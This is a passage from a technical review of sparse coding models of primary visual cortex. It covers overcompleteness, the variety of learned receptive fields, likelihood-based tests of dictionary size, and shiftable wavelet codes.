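The theorem requires images from every possible combination of elements, and one version requires $k+1$ random samples for each. With 200 elements and 7 active, this comes to about 18 trillion images, whereas Olshausen and Field's network was trained on about 400,000 patches. Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments that succeeded with less data than their bounds require. Mairal and colleagues describe a later theorem in which the number of images has to exceed a constant times $n\,m^3$, which here is 800 million times that constant. This theorem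 shows only that the true dictionary lies near a local minimum of the learning cost, and a learning program might settle in a different one.

Both theorems also assume that the data come from a sparse dictionary. Natural images might not, and a model whose reconstructions miss 10% of the variance does not meet Hillar and Sommer's condition. The theorems therefore make it plausible, but do not prove, that different sparse coding programs would find the same features in images.

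Their work started from a question about the wiring between brain areas. Only a small fraction of the neurons in one area send axons to the next, so the receiving area gets a compressed version of the activity. The theorem implies that if the original code was sparse enough, the receiving area could recover it just by learning its own sparse code for the compressed signals. In an experiment with natural image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a random matrix compressed each patch to half as many numbers before learning. The learned elements looked like noise, but correlating the coefficients with the original patches revealed the usual localised, oriented patterns. A neuron in such a network could therefore have an ordinary receptive field even though its input weights looked random.

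## What new features appear as the dictionary grows?

A dictionary trained on natural images learns mostly small striped patches, much like the receptive fields of simple cells, if it has no more elements than the input has dimensions. Larger dictionaries also learn round blobs, long ridges and gratings. But making the code sparser can have a similar effect without enlarging the dictionary, so the variety of receptive fields in V1 is only weak evidence that V1 has a large dictionary.

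### One family of elements becomes three

Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, used the absolute-value penalty to train dictionaries on about a million 16-by-16-pixel patches from 50 photographs. As in the 1996 model, filtering the photographs left fewer independent dimensions than pixels. Each 256-pixel patch had about 100 independent dimensions, so a dictionary of 100 elements served as the complete code.

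The 100 elements resembled Gabor functions. A Gabor function is a wave of light and dark stripes that fades out away from its centre, and is the usual mathematical description of a simple cell's receptive field. Olshausen and colleagues measured the range of stripe widths each element covers (its spatial-frequency bandwidth) and the range of angles it covers (its orientation bandwidth). The elements of the complete code formed a single cluster around 1.5 octaves and 40 degrees, where an octave is a factor of two in stripe width.

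They then trained nine overcomplete dictionaries, one for each combination of ratio (2.5, 5 or 10) and average share of active coefficients (10%, 5% or 1%). The single cluster broke up as the ratio rose or as the active share fell. The split was clearest in the dictionary with 1,024 elements, a ratio of about 10, and 1% of coefficients active, which had three families.

Ridges are long, thin contours. Their length makes them selective for orientation, but they have so few stripes that they cover a wide range of spatial frequencies. Gratings have many parallel stripes and are selective for both orientation and frequency. Blobs are round spots of various sizes with no preferred orientation. A few elements looked like curved contours, but these could have been large blobs cut off by the edge of the patch.

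The larger dictionary added whole families of new features, not just extra Gabor functions between the old ones. The smallest blobs covered the whole patch fairly evenly. The ridges covered all positions and angles without obvious gaps, and were denser near horizontal and vertical, as expected from photographs taken with the camera upright. Only the gratings had patchy coverage.

### Why a blob element is not just a blob filter

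Blob elements have round receptive fields, as LGN neurons do, but competition between elements changes what a blob element's activity means. If the code were linear, a blob element would do little more than an LGN neuron does.

A ridge can silence an overlapping blob, just as an active element silenced its neighbour in the earlier two-pixel example. Suppose the inner product of the ridge and the blob is $c$, between 0 and 1, and the image is an exact copy of the ridge. The match left for the blob is then $c\lambda$, which is below the $\lambda$ it needs to stay active. The blob is therefore silent on a long edge, even when the edge runs straight through it.

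A blob is therefore active only where no ridge or grating fits the image better. Olshausen and colleagues think that ridges suit edges and contours, while blobs suit corners, junctions and the ends of lines. A physiologist who used small spots to map a neuron that behaved like a blob would find a receptive field like an LGN cell's and could easily miss the difference between the two cells.

### Size, sparsity and accuracy changed together

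The percentages in this experiment are a little misleading, because 1% of a large dictionary can be as many elements as 10% of a small one. In round numbers, the average patch had this many active elements:

| Overcompleteness ratio | 10% active | 5% active | 1% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (for comparison) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

A 1% code at a ratio of 10 has as many active elements as a 10% code at a ratio of 1. But the complete dictionary that Olshausen and colleagues trained had 20 active elements per patch. Their clearest example of three families therefore used a dictionary ten times as large as the one that produced a single cluster, with half as many active elements. Because both changed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

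Reconstruction accuracy also varied widely, with signal-to-noise ratios from 3.2 to 27 decibels across the nine conditions, compared with 11 for the complete code. The error is about 48% of the image variance at 3.2 decibels, 8% at 11 and 0.2% at 27. A comparison at a fixed dictionary size would help separate the effect of size from the effect of sparsity.

### Changing the sparsity at a fixed size

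Rehn and Sommer (2007) had already done this at a ratio of 3, in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*. They were responding to Ringach (2002), who found that the edge detectors produced by sparse coding and ICA varied too little to match the receptive fields of real simple cells.

Rehn and Sommer suspected Olshausen and Field's logarithmic penalty, which leaves many small coefficients, and replaced it with a fixed charge $\theta$ for every active unit, however active it is. A unit with coefficient $a$ can reduce the error term by at most $a^2/2$, so using it is worthwhile only if

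$$|a| > \sqrt{2\theta}.$$

With $\theta$ set to 0.31, the threshold is 0.79. Coefficients below this drop out, and the remaining units must together represent the image. In one example with smaller patches, an average of 4.8 of the 192 units were active.

Both networks had the same number of units and were trained on the same kind of patches. The network with the logarithmic penalty learned edge detectors, while the one with the fixed penalty also learned blobs and fields with many stripes. The second network's shapes matched those of 146 macaque cells much better. Rehn and Sommer attribute the variety to the small number of active units, since each unit then represents only a small, tightly selected sample of images.

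This is good evidence that variety doesn't need a larger dictionary. However, the match to the macaque is less impressive than it looks, because Rehn and Sommer tried values of $\theta$ across several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose fields came closest to the biological data. The sparsity of the winning network was therefore fitted rather than predicted. The comparison with the logarithmic penalty is still fair, because they tuned that penalty the same way.

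Rentzeperis and colleagues ran a more complete test with 500 elements for patches of 256 pixels. At equal accuracy, a penalty that closely approximates a count of active elements produced elements with more varied shapes than the absolute-value penalty did. When they made the absolute-value code as sparse as the count-like code, its elements became just as varied. The count-like code lost most, but not quite all, of its variety when they reduced its sparsity to the absolute-value code's original level. The number of active elements seems to matter more than the formula for the penalty.

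The formula greatly affects accuracy, though. The absolute-value code reached that variety only with an error about three times larger, roughly 60% of the image variance instead of 21%. A model of V1 that loses more than half of the image variance is hard to believe, so if V1's variety comes from sparsity at this dictionary size, a penalty closer to a count is more plausible.

A penalty that counts active elements should favour blobs more than one that sums the absolute values of the coefficients. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, point out that adding two crossed Gabor functions and scaling the sum down gives something close to a blob, so a dictionary without blobs can still describe one. Suppose the two Gabor functions have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5. Each then needs a coefficient of $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, to make a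 blob of length 1. Using a dedicated blob element instead lowers the sum of absolute values from 1.15 to 1, a reduction of only 13%, but halves the number of active elements from 2 to 1.

### A spiking network with local learning rules

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, asked whether something like a cortical circuit could learn these features. Olshausen and Field's learning rule uses the whole reconstruction error, to which every active unit contributes, and a real synapse has no obvious access to that. If $n_i$ is the number of spikes from unit $i$, $X_k$ the brightness of pixel $k$ and $Q_{ik}$ the strength of the connection between them, the local rule is

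$$\Delta Q_{ik} \propto n_i\,(X_k - n_i Q_{ik}).$$

It subtracts only unit $i$'s own contribution from the image and leaves out the other units. This does little harm if few of them are active and their activity is unrelated to that of unit $i$, because their contributions mostly average out over many images.

Two more local rules keep the network in that condition. Each unit adjusts its threshold to fire an average of 0.05 spikes per image, and inhibition between two units strengthens when they fire together more often than chance predicts. Without this inhibition, many units could learn the same feature. After training, units with similar fields inhibited each other strongly, a pattern that standard sparse coding builds in through the inner products $C_{ij}$.

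The network had 1,536 units for patches of 256 pixels, and it described each patch with about 75 spikes. It learned small unoriented fields, Gabor-like fields and elongated edge detectors. In a plot of length against width, the model's fields covered the whole range of the macaque fields. However, this comparison included only the 116 of 250 macaque fields to which Zylberberg and colleagues could fit Gabor functions.

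The ratio of 6 is also closer to Rehn and Sommer's ratio of 3 than it appears, because their units could have positive or negative outputs, so each was equivalent to two spiking units. Zylberberg and colleagues did not test how the features depended on network size, and they found much larger networks impractical because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of units. Their result shows that a spiking network with local learning can produce varied features, but it does not show that having six units per pixel caused the variety.

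### Broader tuning in larger dictionaries

Rentzeperis and colleagues did vary the size, and looked at how sharply each element was tuned to orientation. Their measure is the circular variance. If an element's response to a grating at angle $\theta_k$ is $\alpha_k$, then

$$V = 1 - \left|\frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\,e^{2i\theta_k}}{\sum_k \alpha_k}\right|,$$

which is 0 for an element that responds to a single orientation and 1 for an element that responds equally to all of them.

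With 500 elements, most were sharply tuned under every penalty. With 2,000, the peak of the distribution moved towards broader tuning. Neither dictionary reproduced the distribution in macaque V1, which is much flatter, with more similar numbers of sharply and broadly tuned neurons. In an earlier preprint, Rentzeperis and colleagues concluded that 500 elements were enough to give both sharp and broad tuning, as in V1. In the published version, they suggest that V1's separate pools of neurons differ in overcompleteness and together cover the full range of tuning. This would fit the data, but they did not model it.

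Broader tuning on average is compatible with the narrow ridges that appeared in the 2009 experiment. A dictionary that gains both blobs and ridges has more elements at both extremes, so its average tuning can become broader or narrower.

The ratios in these experiments are easier to compare on a common scale. All of the models below used patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs with similar filtering. If that filtering always left about 100 dimensions, as Olshausen and colleagues estimated for theirs, the ratios are:

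| Dictionary | Elements | Ratio to pixels | Ratio to 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and colleagues, complete | 100 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Rentzeperis and colleagues, smaller | 500 | 2 | 5 |
| Rehn and Sommer | 768 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Olshausen and colleagues, largest | 1,024 | 4 | 10 |
| Zylberberg and colleagues, opposite signs merged | 768 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Rentzeperis and colleagues, larger | 2,000 | 8 | 20 |

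The smaller dictionary of Rentzeperis and colleagues is therefore about five times overcomplete by the 2009 standard. It contains varied shapes, so these don't require a ratio of 10, but this doesn't show that a nearly complete dictionary would produce them.

### Is variety a sign of a large dictionary?

Variety is not strong evidence for a large dictionary, because small dictionaries seem able to produce it and large ones don't seem to always do so. Besides sparsity, the way elements combine has a large effect. Bornschein and colleagues compared the usual sum with a rule in which each pixel takes its value from whichever active element is strongest there. This rule is closer to what happens when one object hides part of another. Two crossed Gabor functions can't make a blob under it, so the dictionary has to include blobs.

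It did include many blobs, and their number hardly depended on the size of the dictionary. Standard sparse coding learned somewhat more blobs as its dictionary grew, but always relatively few. Bornschein and colleagues estimated the sparsity from the images, which avoids the weakness of setting it by hand in Rehn and Sommer's comparison. Their models also used fewer active elements as the dictionary grew, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to the change in sparsity.

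Macaques, ferrets and mice all have more blob-like fields than the models that add elements predict, but fewer than the occlusion model tends to predict. The occlusion model also reconstructed four example patches much less accurately than standard sparse coding did. It is a reasonable alternative explanation for blob-like fields in V1, but not clearly a better one.

It is also unclear how varied V1 receptive fields are. Rentzeperis and colleagues compared their dictionary elements with 119 receptive fields that other researchers had extracted from macaque V1 recordings, using natural images as stimuli. Most fields were round or slightly elongated, and they best matched the less sparse, less varied dictionaries. Rehn and Sommer found the opposite. Rentzeperis and colleagues suggest that they may have explored a wider range of sparsity levels, or that the optimisation methods differ. Until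 someone resolves this disagreement, the V1 data are little help in deciding which dictionary is right.

A large dictionary can also have little variety. When Olshausen and colleagues trained a different model on films and rewarded smooth change over time, the elements stayed Gabor-like even at a ratio of 4. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (*Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, 2021) used convolutional sparse coding, which repeats each learned pattern at every position. They trained sets of 16 to 256 patterns and obtained corners, curves and crosses as well as blobs, but beyond a certain number, additional patterns mostly resembled existing ones.

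Wu and colleagues also tested whether such patterns help predict the responses of 1,413 neurons in the upper layers of macaque V1 to up to 9,500 black and white shapes. Models that started from the learned patterns predicted better than models that started from Gabor functions, especially for neurons that earlier work had found to prefer complex shapes. This is more direct evidence for features beyond Gabor functions than a resemblance between pictures of receptive fields. Most of the stimuli were corners, curves and similar shapes, so the advantage may be smaller for ordinary scenes. The result also does not show how many such features V1 has.

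*On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) adds another possible source of variety. It derives a range of receptive field shapes from how images change with viewing conditions, without training on any images. The theory is meant to complement sparse coding by predicting the shapes that a learning method might arrive at after training on enough objects from enough viewpoints. If it is right, the variety in V1 reflects the variety of views, but deriving a particular overcompleteness ratio from this would take a separate argument.

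None of these experiments comes near the overcompleteness of V1. Rehn and Sommer quote an estimate of about 100,000 V1 neurons for 196 input fibres, a ratio of roughly 500, while the largest ratio in the table is 20. Nobody knows whether new families of features would keep appearing between 20 and 500 or whether the existing ones would just become more finely spaced.

Some of the extra units might not become image features. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, let a sparse coding network learn which units should support or suppress each other, in addition to the competition between units with overlapping features. The elements were still Gabor-like after training on natural scenes, but after training on photographs of faces, more than 30% of the units had lost almost all connection to the pixels. These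 units added nothing visible to the reconstruction, yet the network became much worse at restoring very noisy faces when Yun and colleagues removed their influence on the other units. Faces are far more uniform than natural scenes, so V1 may have no such units. If it does, a count of its neurons would overstate the size of its dictionary even if no two neurons shared a feature.

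## Do natural images call for a highly overcomplete code?

Statistical tests on patches of natural photographs support far smaller dictionaries than V1's neuron count would allow. In the strictest test, the best overcompleteness ratio was between 1 and 1.3. A later test, in which the distribution of the coefficients was learned from the images, showed some benefit from ratios of 3 to 4, but nearly all of the improvement came from the first doubling. Ratios near 10 give sparser codes, but a sparser code is not necessarily a better model of images or a shorter description of them.

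### A score that penalises needless elements

A larger dictionary can nearly always fit its training images better, just as a curve with more adjustable constants can pass closer to a set of points. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007), in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, therefore compared models by their marginal likelihood. This is the probability that a model $M$ gives to the images $Y$, averaged over all the values that its parameters $\theta$ could have had:

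$$P(Y \mid M) = \int P(Y \mid \theta, M)\,P(\theta \mid M)\,d\theta$$

Suppose model A has one parameter with ten equally likely values. One value gives the data a probability of 0.01 and the others give practically zero, so the marginal likelihood is 0.001. Model B has two such parameters, and one of their hundred combinations gives the data a probability of 0.02 while the rest give practically zero. B's best fit is twice as good as A's, but its marginal likelihood is only 0.0002. To match A's marginal likelihood, B's best fit would have to be ten times as good as A's. If B's second parameter didn't affect the fit, the two models would have the same marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood therefore penalizes parameters that need precise values but don't improve the fit enough to make up for it.

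Calculating this score for every combination of dictionary size and sparsity would take too long, so Berkes and colleagues used a pruning method called automatic relevance determination. It starts with more elements than the images should need, gives each a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and estimates the prior's width from the data. A useful element stays long, and its prior stays wide. If an element contributes little, the prior shortens it, which in turn narrows the prior, and this repeats until the element has practically vanished. In the test runs, the elements typically grew until the dictionary was as overcomplete as the model allowed, and then some of them collapsed.

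For the coefficients, they assumed a Student-t distribution:

$$P(a) \propto \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\alpha s^2}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}$$

The distribution's negative logarithm has the same form as Olshausen and Field's logarithmic penalty. A large $\alpha$ makes the distribution nearly Gaussian, and a small one gives it a sharp peak and heavy tails. Berkes and colleagues chose the scale $s$ so that the variance is 1, which requires $\alpha > 2$. At $\alpha = 2.09$, half the coefficients lie within 0.17 of zero, compared with 0.67 for a Gaussian.

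The model also requires the posterior, which is the probability of each possible code given the image. In a sparse, overcomplete model, the posterior can have many peaks, one for each good description. The pruning method replaces it with a single-peaked distribution. This is fast but makes very sparse models look worse than they are. Berkes and colleagues therefore used pruning only to find the best dictionary size at each level of sparsity. To compare the levels, they estimated the marginal likelihood with a slower sampling method without this bias.

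### At most 1.3 elements per dimension

Berkes and colleagues first tested the procedure on a problem whose answer they knew. They generated two-dimensional data from three elements 60 degrees apart, arranged like the three arrows in the earlier example, and started the model with seven elements. The model kept three at every level of sparsity except the sparsest, where it kept five.

For a more realistic check, they trained dictionaries of fixed sizes on natural images and used them to generate artificial patches. The procedure recovered true ratios between 0.5 and 2. It underestimated ratios between 2.5 and 3, and for ratios above 3 its estimate stayed at 3, the maximum the starting dictionary allowed.

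They then took patches of 9 by 9 pixels from 36 photographs and used principal component analysis to reduce them from 81 dimensions to 36. They ran the procedure at 20 levels of sparsity, each time starting with 108 elements and using a new batch of 3,600 patches in each of 500 iterations. The final ratios were between 1 and 1.3, so no more than about 47 of the 108 elements remained. These ratios are well within the range that the procedure had recovered correctly.

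The marginal likelihood rose with sparsity up to the sparsest setting, $\alpha = 2.09$. Berkes and colleagues had expected sparser codes to have larger dictionaries, since more specialised features should be needed less often. The overcompleteness ratio rose only slightly with sparsity.

In *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection* (2008), Turner, Berkes and Sahani concluded that linear sparse coding models are not sufficient to explain V1's overcomplete code. This assumes that V1's code is highly overcomplete. If every reduction to the macaque neuron count applied at once, V1's ratio would be about 1.3, the same as the estimate for natural images, and there would be nothing to explain. But if V1's ratio is even 10, and the estimate for natural images holds up, the conclusion seriously challenges sparse coding as an explanation of V1's ratio.

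### How much depends on the prior

The Student-t distribution is the weakest part of the test. A single parameter, $\alpha$, controls both the peak and the tails, so a prior that puts many coefficients near zero also predicts a few enormous ones. Berkes and colleagues doubted that real images contain such extreme values. They tried a second family of priors, which also gave only modest overcompleteness but fitted the images less well than the Student-t.

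Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge, in *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler* (2012), learned the shape of the prior instead. They modelled each coefficient's distribution as a mixture of ten Gaussians, all centred on zero, and fitted the widths to the images. They also sampled from the posterior, so they did not have to assume that it had a single peak.

With the learned priors, the model used dictionaries at least three times overcomplete. These priors kept most coefficients close to zero, with an occasional large value. When Theis and colleagues fixed the prior to a Laplace distribution, which corresponds to the absolute-value penalty, the dictionary was barely overcomplete.

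The Laplace model produced a small dictionary even though it used the same sampling method as the model with learned priors, so an unsuitable prior is enough to produce one without the single-peaked approximation used in 2007. The approximation may also have lowered the 2007 ratios, and Theis and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not repeat the Student-t test with their sampler. In the two-dimensional check, though, the 2007 procedure's only error at high sparsity was to keep too many elements.

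Theis and colleagues then measured how much probability each model gave to 10,000 test patches. The scores for patches of 8 by 8 pixels, where higher is better, were:

| Model | Ratio | Log-likelihood (bits per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 1 | 1.25 |
| Sparse coding | 2 | 1.36 |
| Sparse coding | 3 | 1.38 |
| Sparse coding | 4 | 1.39 |
| Filter model | 2 | 1.41 |
| Filter model | 3 | 1.46 |
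| Filter model | 4 | 1.49 |
| One Gaussian pattern with variable contrast | – | 1.41 |

Doubling the complete dictionary adds 0.11 bits per pixel, or 7 bits for a 64-pixel patch, so the larger model gives a typical patch about 130 times the probability that the complete model does. Doubling it again adds only 2 bits per patch. The 2007 ratios therefore seem too low, but the corrected ratios are somewhere between 2 and 4, far below the hundreds suggested by a simple count of V1 neurons.

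Larger patches have room for longer contours, so they might need a larger dictionary. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the first doubling of the dictionary again added 0.11 bits per pixel, and the second added 0.04. Patch size doesn't seem to matter much in this range, although neither size includes the larger structures in a scene.

The penalty for extra parameters is also unlikely to explain the 2007 result. By a standard approximation, a model with $p$ more parameters must improve the total log-likelihood of $N$ patches by about $\tfrac{p}{2}\ln N$ to offset this penalty. Each element in the 2007 test had 36 parameters, so with 3,600 patches it had to improve the log-likelihood by about 0.06 bits per patch. Doubling the dictionary from 36 to 72 elements would have required an improvement of about 2 bits per patch. Theis and colleagues found a larger improvement than that, even allowing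 for their larger patches.

For an animal that sees millions of images, the penalty per image would be negligible. Repeating the same patterns at different positions can also avoid the penalty. *Replicating Kernels with a Short Stride Allows Sparse Reconstructions* (2014) points out that placing the copies closer together raises the overcompleteness ratio without adding parameters.

### The assumption of independent coefficients

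The model in the bottom row of the likelihood table is a more serious problem for sparse coding than any of the ratios. It has no dictionary of features, yet it scores higher than sparse coding with a ratio of 4. It draws a whole patch from one Gaussian distribution and multiplies it by a random contrast. It does well because contrast varies from patch to patch, so if one part of a patch has strong contrast, the rest probably does too. Sparse coding can't represent this dependence because it assumes that the coefficients are independent.

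The filter models in the table are of the kind Teh and colleagues proposed, whose outputs need not be independent. They gain 0.08 bits per pixel when the ratio rises from 2 to 4, compared with 0.03 for sparse coding. Theis and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to be too high for the filter model and too low for sparse coding, so the gap between the two may be smaller. The best ratio therefore depends on how the model lets features combine, as well as on the images.

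Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics*, came to doubt the same assumption. Their prior allows exact zeros, and each coefficient has a probability $\pi$ of being active. On patches of 8 by 8 pixels, they started with 256 elements, a ratio of 4, and fixed $\pi$ at 0.5. A little more than half of the elements kept a significant length, which gives a ratio of slightly more than 2. This is weak evidence about sparse codes, because a model in which half the elements are active at any time is hardly sparse. The coefficients also cannot be negative, so a ratio of 2 in this model may correspond to only about 1 in a model with coefficients of either sign.

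When Fang and colleagues let the model learn $\pi$ as well, $\pi$ fell in proportion as the dictionary grew, so the average number of active elements per image stayed nearly constant. A test on artificial images of horizontal and vertical bars suggests a reason. Given twice as many elements as there were bars, the model learned each bar twice and used each copy half as often. The model may also have learned near-copies instead of new features from natural images, but a constant number of active elements does not prove this. Fang and colleagues think that a large dictionary may lose its value when a model treats the coefficients as independent, and they recommend models that learn which elements tend to occur together.

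### Sparser codes and shorter codes

The constant number of active elements conflicts with an earlier result. Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, found that as the ratio approached 10, a given reconstruction quality required a smaller sum of absolute coefficients, and the coefficients declined more steeply from largest to smallest. These larger dictionaries also contained the new types of element described earlier. Fang and colleagues report that the number of elements needed per image also fell in Olshausen's work. They suggest the results may differ because Olshausen learned from the single best code for each image, whereas they sampled from many codes.

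A lower sum of absolute coefficients is an advantage if neural activity uses a lot of energy, but we can't use it to tell when a dictionary is too large. Adding an element never raises the lowest possible sum, because the code can leave the new element unused. At the extreme, a dictionary with a separate element for every possible image would need only one active element per image. To choose a size, we need to know how quickly the sum falls as the dictionary grows, and whether the reduction in activity justifies the extra neurons.

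A large dictionary has a disadvantage when codes are compared by their length in bits, because specifying which elements are active takes more bits when there are more to choose from. Choosing 7 elements from 200 takes 41 bits. If each coefficient takes another 5 bits, the whole description takes 76. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 elements can describe the same image equally well with 5 active elements. The choice takes 43 bits and the coefficients take 25, for a total of 68, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter code. But if it needs 6 active elements, the total is 80 bits, and its code is longer than the smaller dictionary's even though it is sparser.

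Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000), in *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, argued that larger dictionaries can match the distribution of the data more closely and so allow shorter codes. The first direct comparison on natural images instead found a longer code for the larger dictionary. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, learned dictionaries of 64 and 128 elements for 8-by-8-pixel patches and estimated the number of bits needed to code new patches to the same precision. The estimate based on the probability of the images under each model was 4.69 bits per pixel for the complete, 64-element dictionary and 6.28 for the 128-element one.

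A second estimate, based on the spread of the coefficients, rose from 4.11 to 6.81 bits per pixel with the larger dictionary, which has two coefficients per pixel. The number of bits per coefficient fell from 4.11 to 3.4, but this was much too little to offset having twice as many coefficients.

The increase probably reflects the coding model more than the images. An ideal coder with 128 elements could always ignore 64 of them and use almost no extra bits, so a good larger dictionary should never be much worse than a smaller one. Lewicki and Olshausen used a Laplace prior, which they considered not sparse enough for an overcomplete code, and a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Theis and colleagues replaced both, and the larger dictionary then performed better. Their likelihoods apply directly to coding, because each extra bit of log-likelihood shortens the ideal code by one bit.

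Likelihood and code length can still diverge when a coder sends a single description of each image. Suppose a model replaces one element with two identical copies, each active half as often. The likelihood hardly changes, because it sums the probabilities of both descriptions. But the coder needs an extra bit to specify which copy it used, even though the choice doesn't affect the image.

Modest overcompleteness has helped in a compression test. In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture* (2000), Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki learned a few small patterns and repeated them across positions and scales. Three patterns make a complete code, and four make a code that is about 1.33 times overcomplete. At the same bit rate, four patterns gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.9 decibels, compared with 11.2 for three, or about 15% less squared error. A standard wavelet code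 designed for fingerprints reached 11.4. At higher compression, the learned codes lost their advantage, most likely because their patterns overlap, so rounding the coefficients causes larger errors.

### Performance on a task

Denoising is a fairer test of a large dictionary than sparsity, because having too many elements can make denoising worse. With enough elements, some will happen to match the noise, and the model will keep that noise. Olshausen found that denoising continued to improve at higher overcompleteness ratios, but only modestly. His dictionaries were therefore not too large for this task, though smaller ones gave most of the benefit.

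The best dictionary size for accurate reconstruction may also depend on the penalty. The absolute-value penalty was the least accurate at every size that Rentzeperis and colleagues tested. Among the alternatives, a penalty based on the square roots of the coefficients became more accurate than one based on counting active elements once the dictionary had more than 2,000 elements.

V1 does not necessarily perform any of these tasks. Berkes and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that the visual system implements an optimal generative model, one that gives natural images the highest possible probability. Inferring V1's features from this hypothesis is risky. In the likelihood table, a model with no localised features scores higher than a fourfold dictionary of them, which is not a good reason to conclude that V1 has no use for edge detectors. If V1 has to support recognition or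 movement, a feature could be useful even if it adds almost nothing to the probability of a photograph.

These tests also used still, greyscale photographs. Colour and motion could raise or lower the best ratio, just as they could for the neuron count.

The linear model may also underestimate the number of features in the world, because real objects hide one another instead of adding together. In their talk, Berkes and colleagues proposed generating images from a large set of features that combine nonlinearly, then fitting the linear model to those images. If the fitted model kept only a few elements, a ratio of 1.3 for natural images would be compatible with a much larger number of underlying features.

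## What does overcompleteness add in invariance?

Extra elements let a code of small, local features change gradually as the image moves, and let a sum over a few of its coefficients stay nearly constant. A complete code of local features usually can't do this. But a sparse code with many extra elements can still switch abruptly from one element to another, so it needs something else to keep it stable.

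A code is equivariant if moving the input changes the code in a corresponding way. It is invariant if moving the input leaves the code, or some part of it, unchanged. An animal can use both, because it should recognise a branch wherever the image falls on the retina and also needs to know where the branch is.

### An edge that vanishes when it moves

A wavelet code describes a signal with copies of one small pattern at regular positions and in several sizes. The simplest is the Haar code, which divides the pixels into pairs and records a difference and a sum for each pair:

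$$d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad s = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Four pixels give two differences and two sums, so the code is complete. Suppose the pixels are $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, with an edge in the middle. Each pair is uniform, so both differences are 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the pixels become $(0, 1, 1, 1)$. The edge now falls inside the first pair, and the differences are −0.707 and 0. A neuron that carried the first difference would be silent for the first position of the edge and active for the second.

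The code still contains all the information, but a later neuron that detected edges from the differences would miss half of them. In the first image the edge appears only in the sums, which are 0 and 1.414, and in the second it appears in both the sums and the differences.

We can fix this by taking the difference of every neighbouring pair, including the pair in the middle:

| Pixels | Differences of separate pairs | Differences of all neighbouring pairs |
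|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.707, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | (−0.707, 0) | (−0.707, 0, 0) |

The response in the last column changes position but not size, so these differences are equivariant. Their sum of squares is 0.5 in both rows, so it is invariant. For the separate pairs, the sum of squares rises from 0 to 0.5. In a long row of pixels, this improvement requires about twice as many differences as separate pairs.

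More elaborate wavelets have the same problem. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) took a signal identical to one element of a complete wavelet code, so only one coefficient was nonzero. When they shifted the signal by one sample, many coefficients became nonzero, including those for patterns of other sizes.

### The shiftability condition

Keeping a response at every possible position would be wasteful. Simoncelli and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker. They group the copies of a pattern that have the same size and orientation into a band. A band is shiftable if one can calculate the response at any position $x_0$ from the responses $y_n$ that the band keeps:

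$$r(x_0) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} b_n(x_0)\,y_n$$

The weights $b_n$ depend on the position but not on the image. It matters that the sum uses only one band, because one could always rebuild the image from all the bands of a complete code and then calculate any response.

To see how many responses a band has to keep, think of its filter as a sum of waves. Moving the filter by $x_0$ changes the phase of a wave of frequency $k$ by $kx_0$. If the kept responses are at positions $x_n$, the weights must reproduce this change for every frequency in the filter:

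$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} b_n(x_0)\,e^{ikx_n} = e^{ikx_0}$$

This gives one equation per frequency and one unknown per kept response. The equations have a solution for every shift only if the band keeps at least as many responses as its filter has frequencies.

For the Haar differences, suppose the four pixels form a ring, so that the last is next to the first. The difference filter then has three of the four possible frequencies, because its response to uniform brightness is zero. The separate pairs give only two responses, which is too few. Three are enough, because the four differences around the ring add up to zero, so the fourth is minus the sum of the other three.

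Simoncelli and colleagues also proved that a band with evenly spaced responses is shiftable, meaning that the responses in between can be calculated, if and only if its sum of squares stays the same for every shift of every image.

The argument also applies to orientation. They built an image code called the steerable pyramid, whose filters vary with angle as

$$\cos^3\theta = \tfrac34\cos\theta + \tfrac14\cos3\theta.$$

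This function has four frequencies (1 and 3, each with a positive and a negative sign), so four filters 45 degrees apart are enough to calculate the response at any angle. The finest level of the pyramid keeps all four responses at every pixel, and each coarser level has a quarter as many positions as the one before. The number of coefficients per pixel is therefore

$$4\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{16}{3} \approx 5.3.$$

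They tested the benefit on a pair of random-dot images, one for each eye, in which a central rectangle had moved sideways by one pixel. A program that estimated this displacement from a single band recovered the rectangle's depth well from the pyramid but poorly from a complete wavelet code. This was only one artificial example, but they point out that a better estimator would not solve the problem, because a single wavelet band has irreversibly lost some of the information.

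The pyramid is not shiftable in size. When an object comes closer and its image grows, activity still moves between bands, and one can't calculate this change from the position or orientation bands alone. A code that thins out both positions and sizes can't be exactly shiftable in both, because shiftability in position requires filters with a limited range of frequencies and shiftability in size requires filters with a limited extent in space. No filter has both properties, so in practice a code has to keep more responses or be only approximately shiftable.

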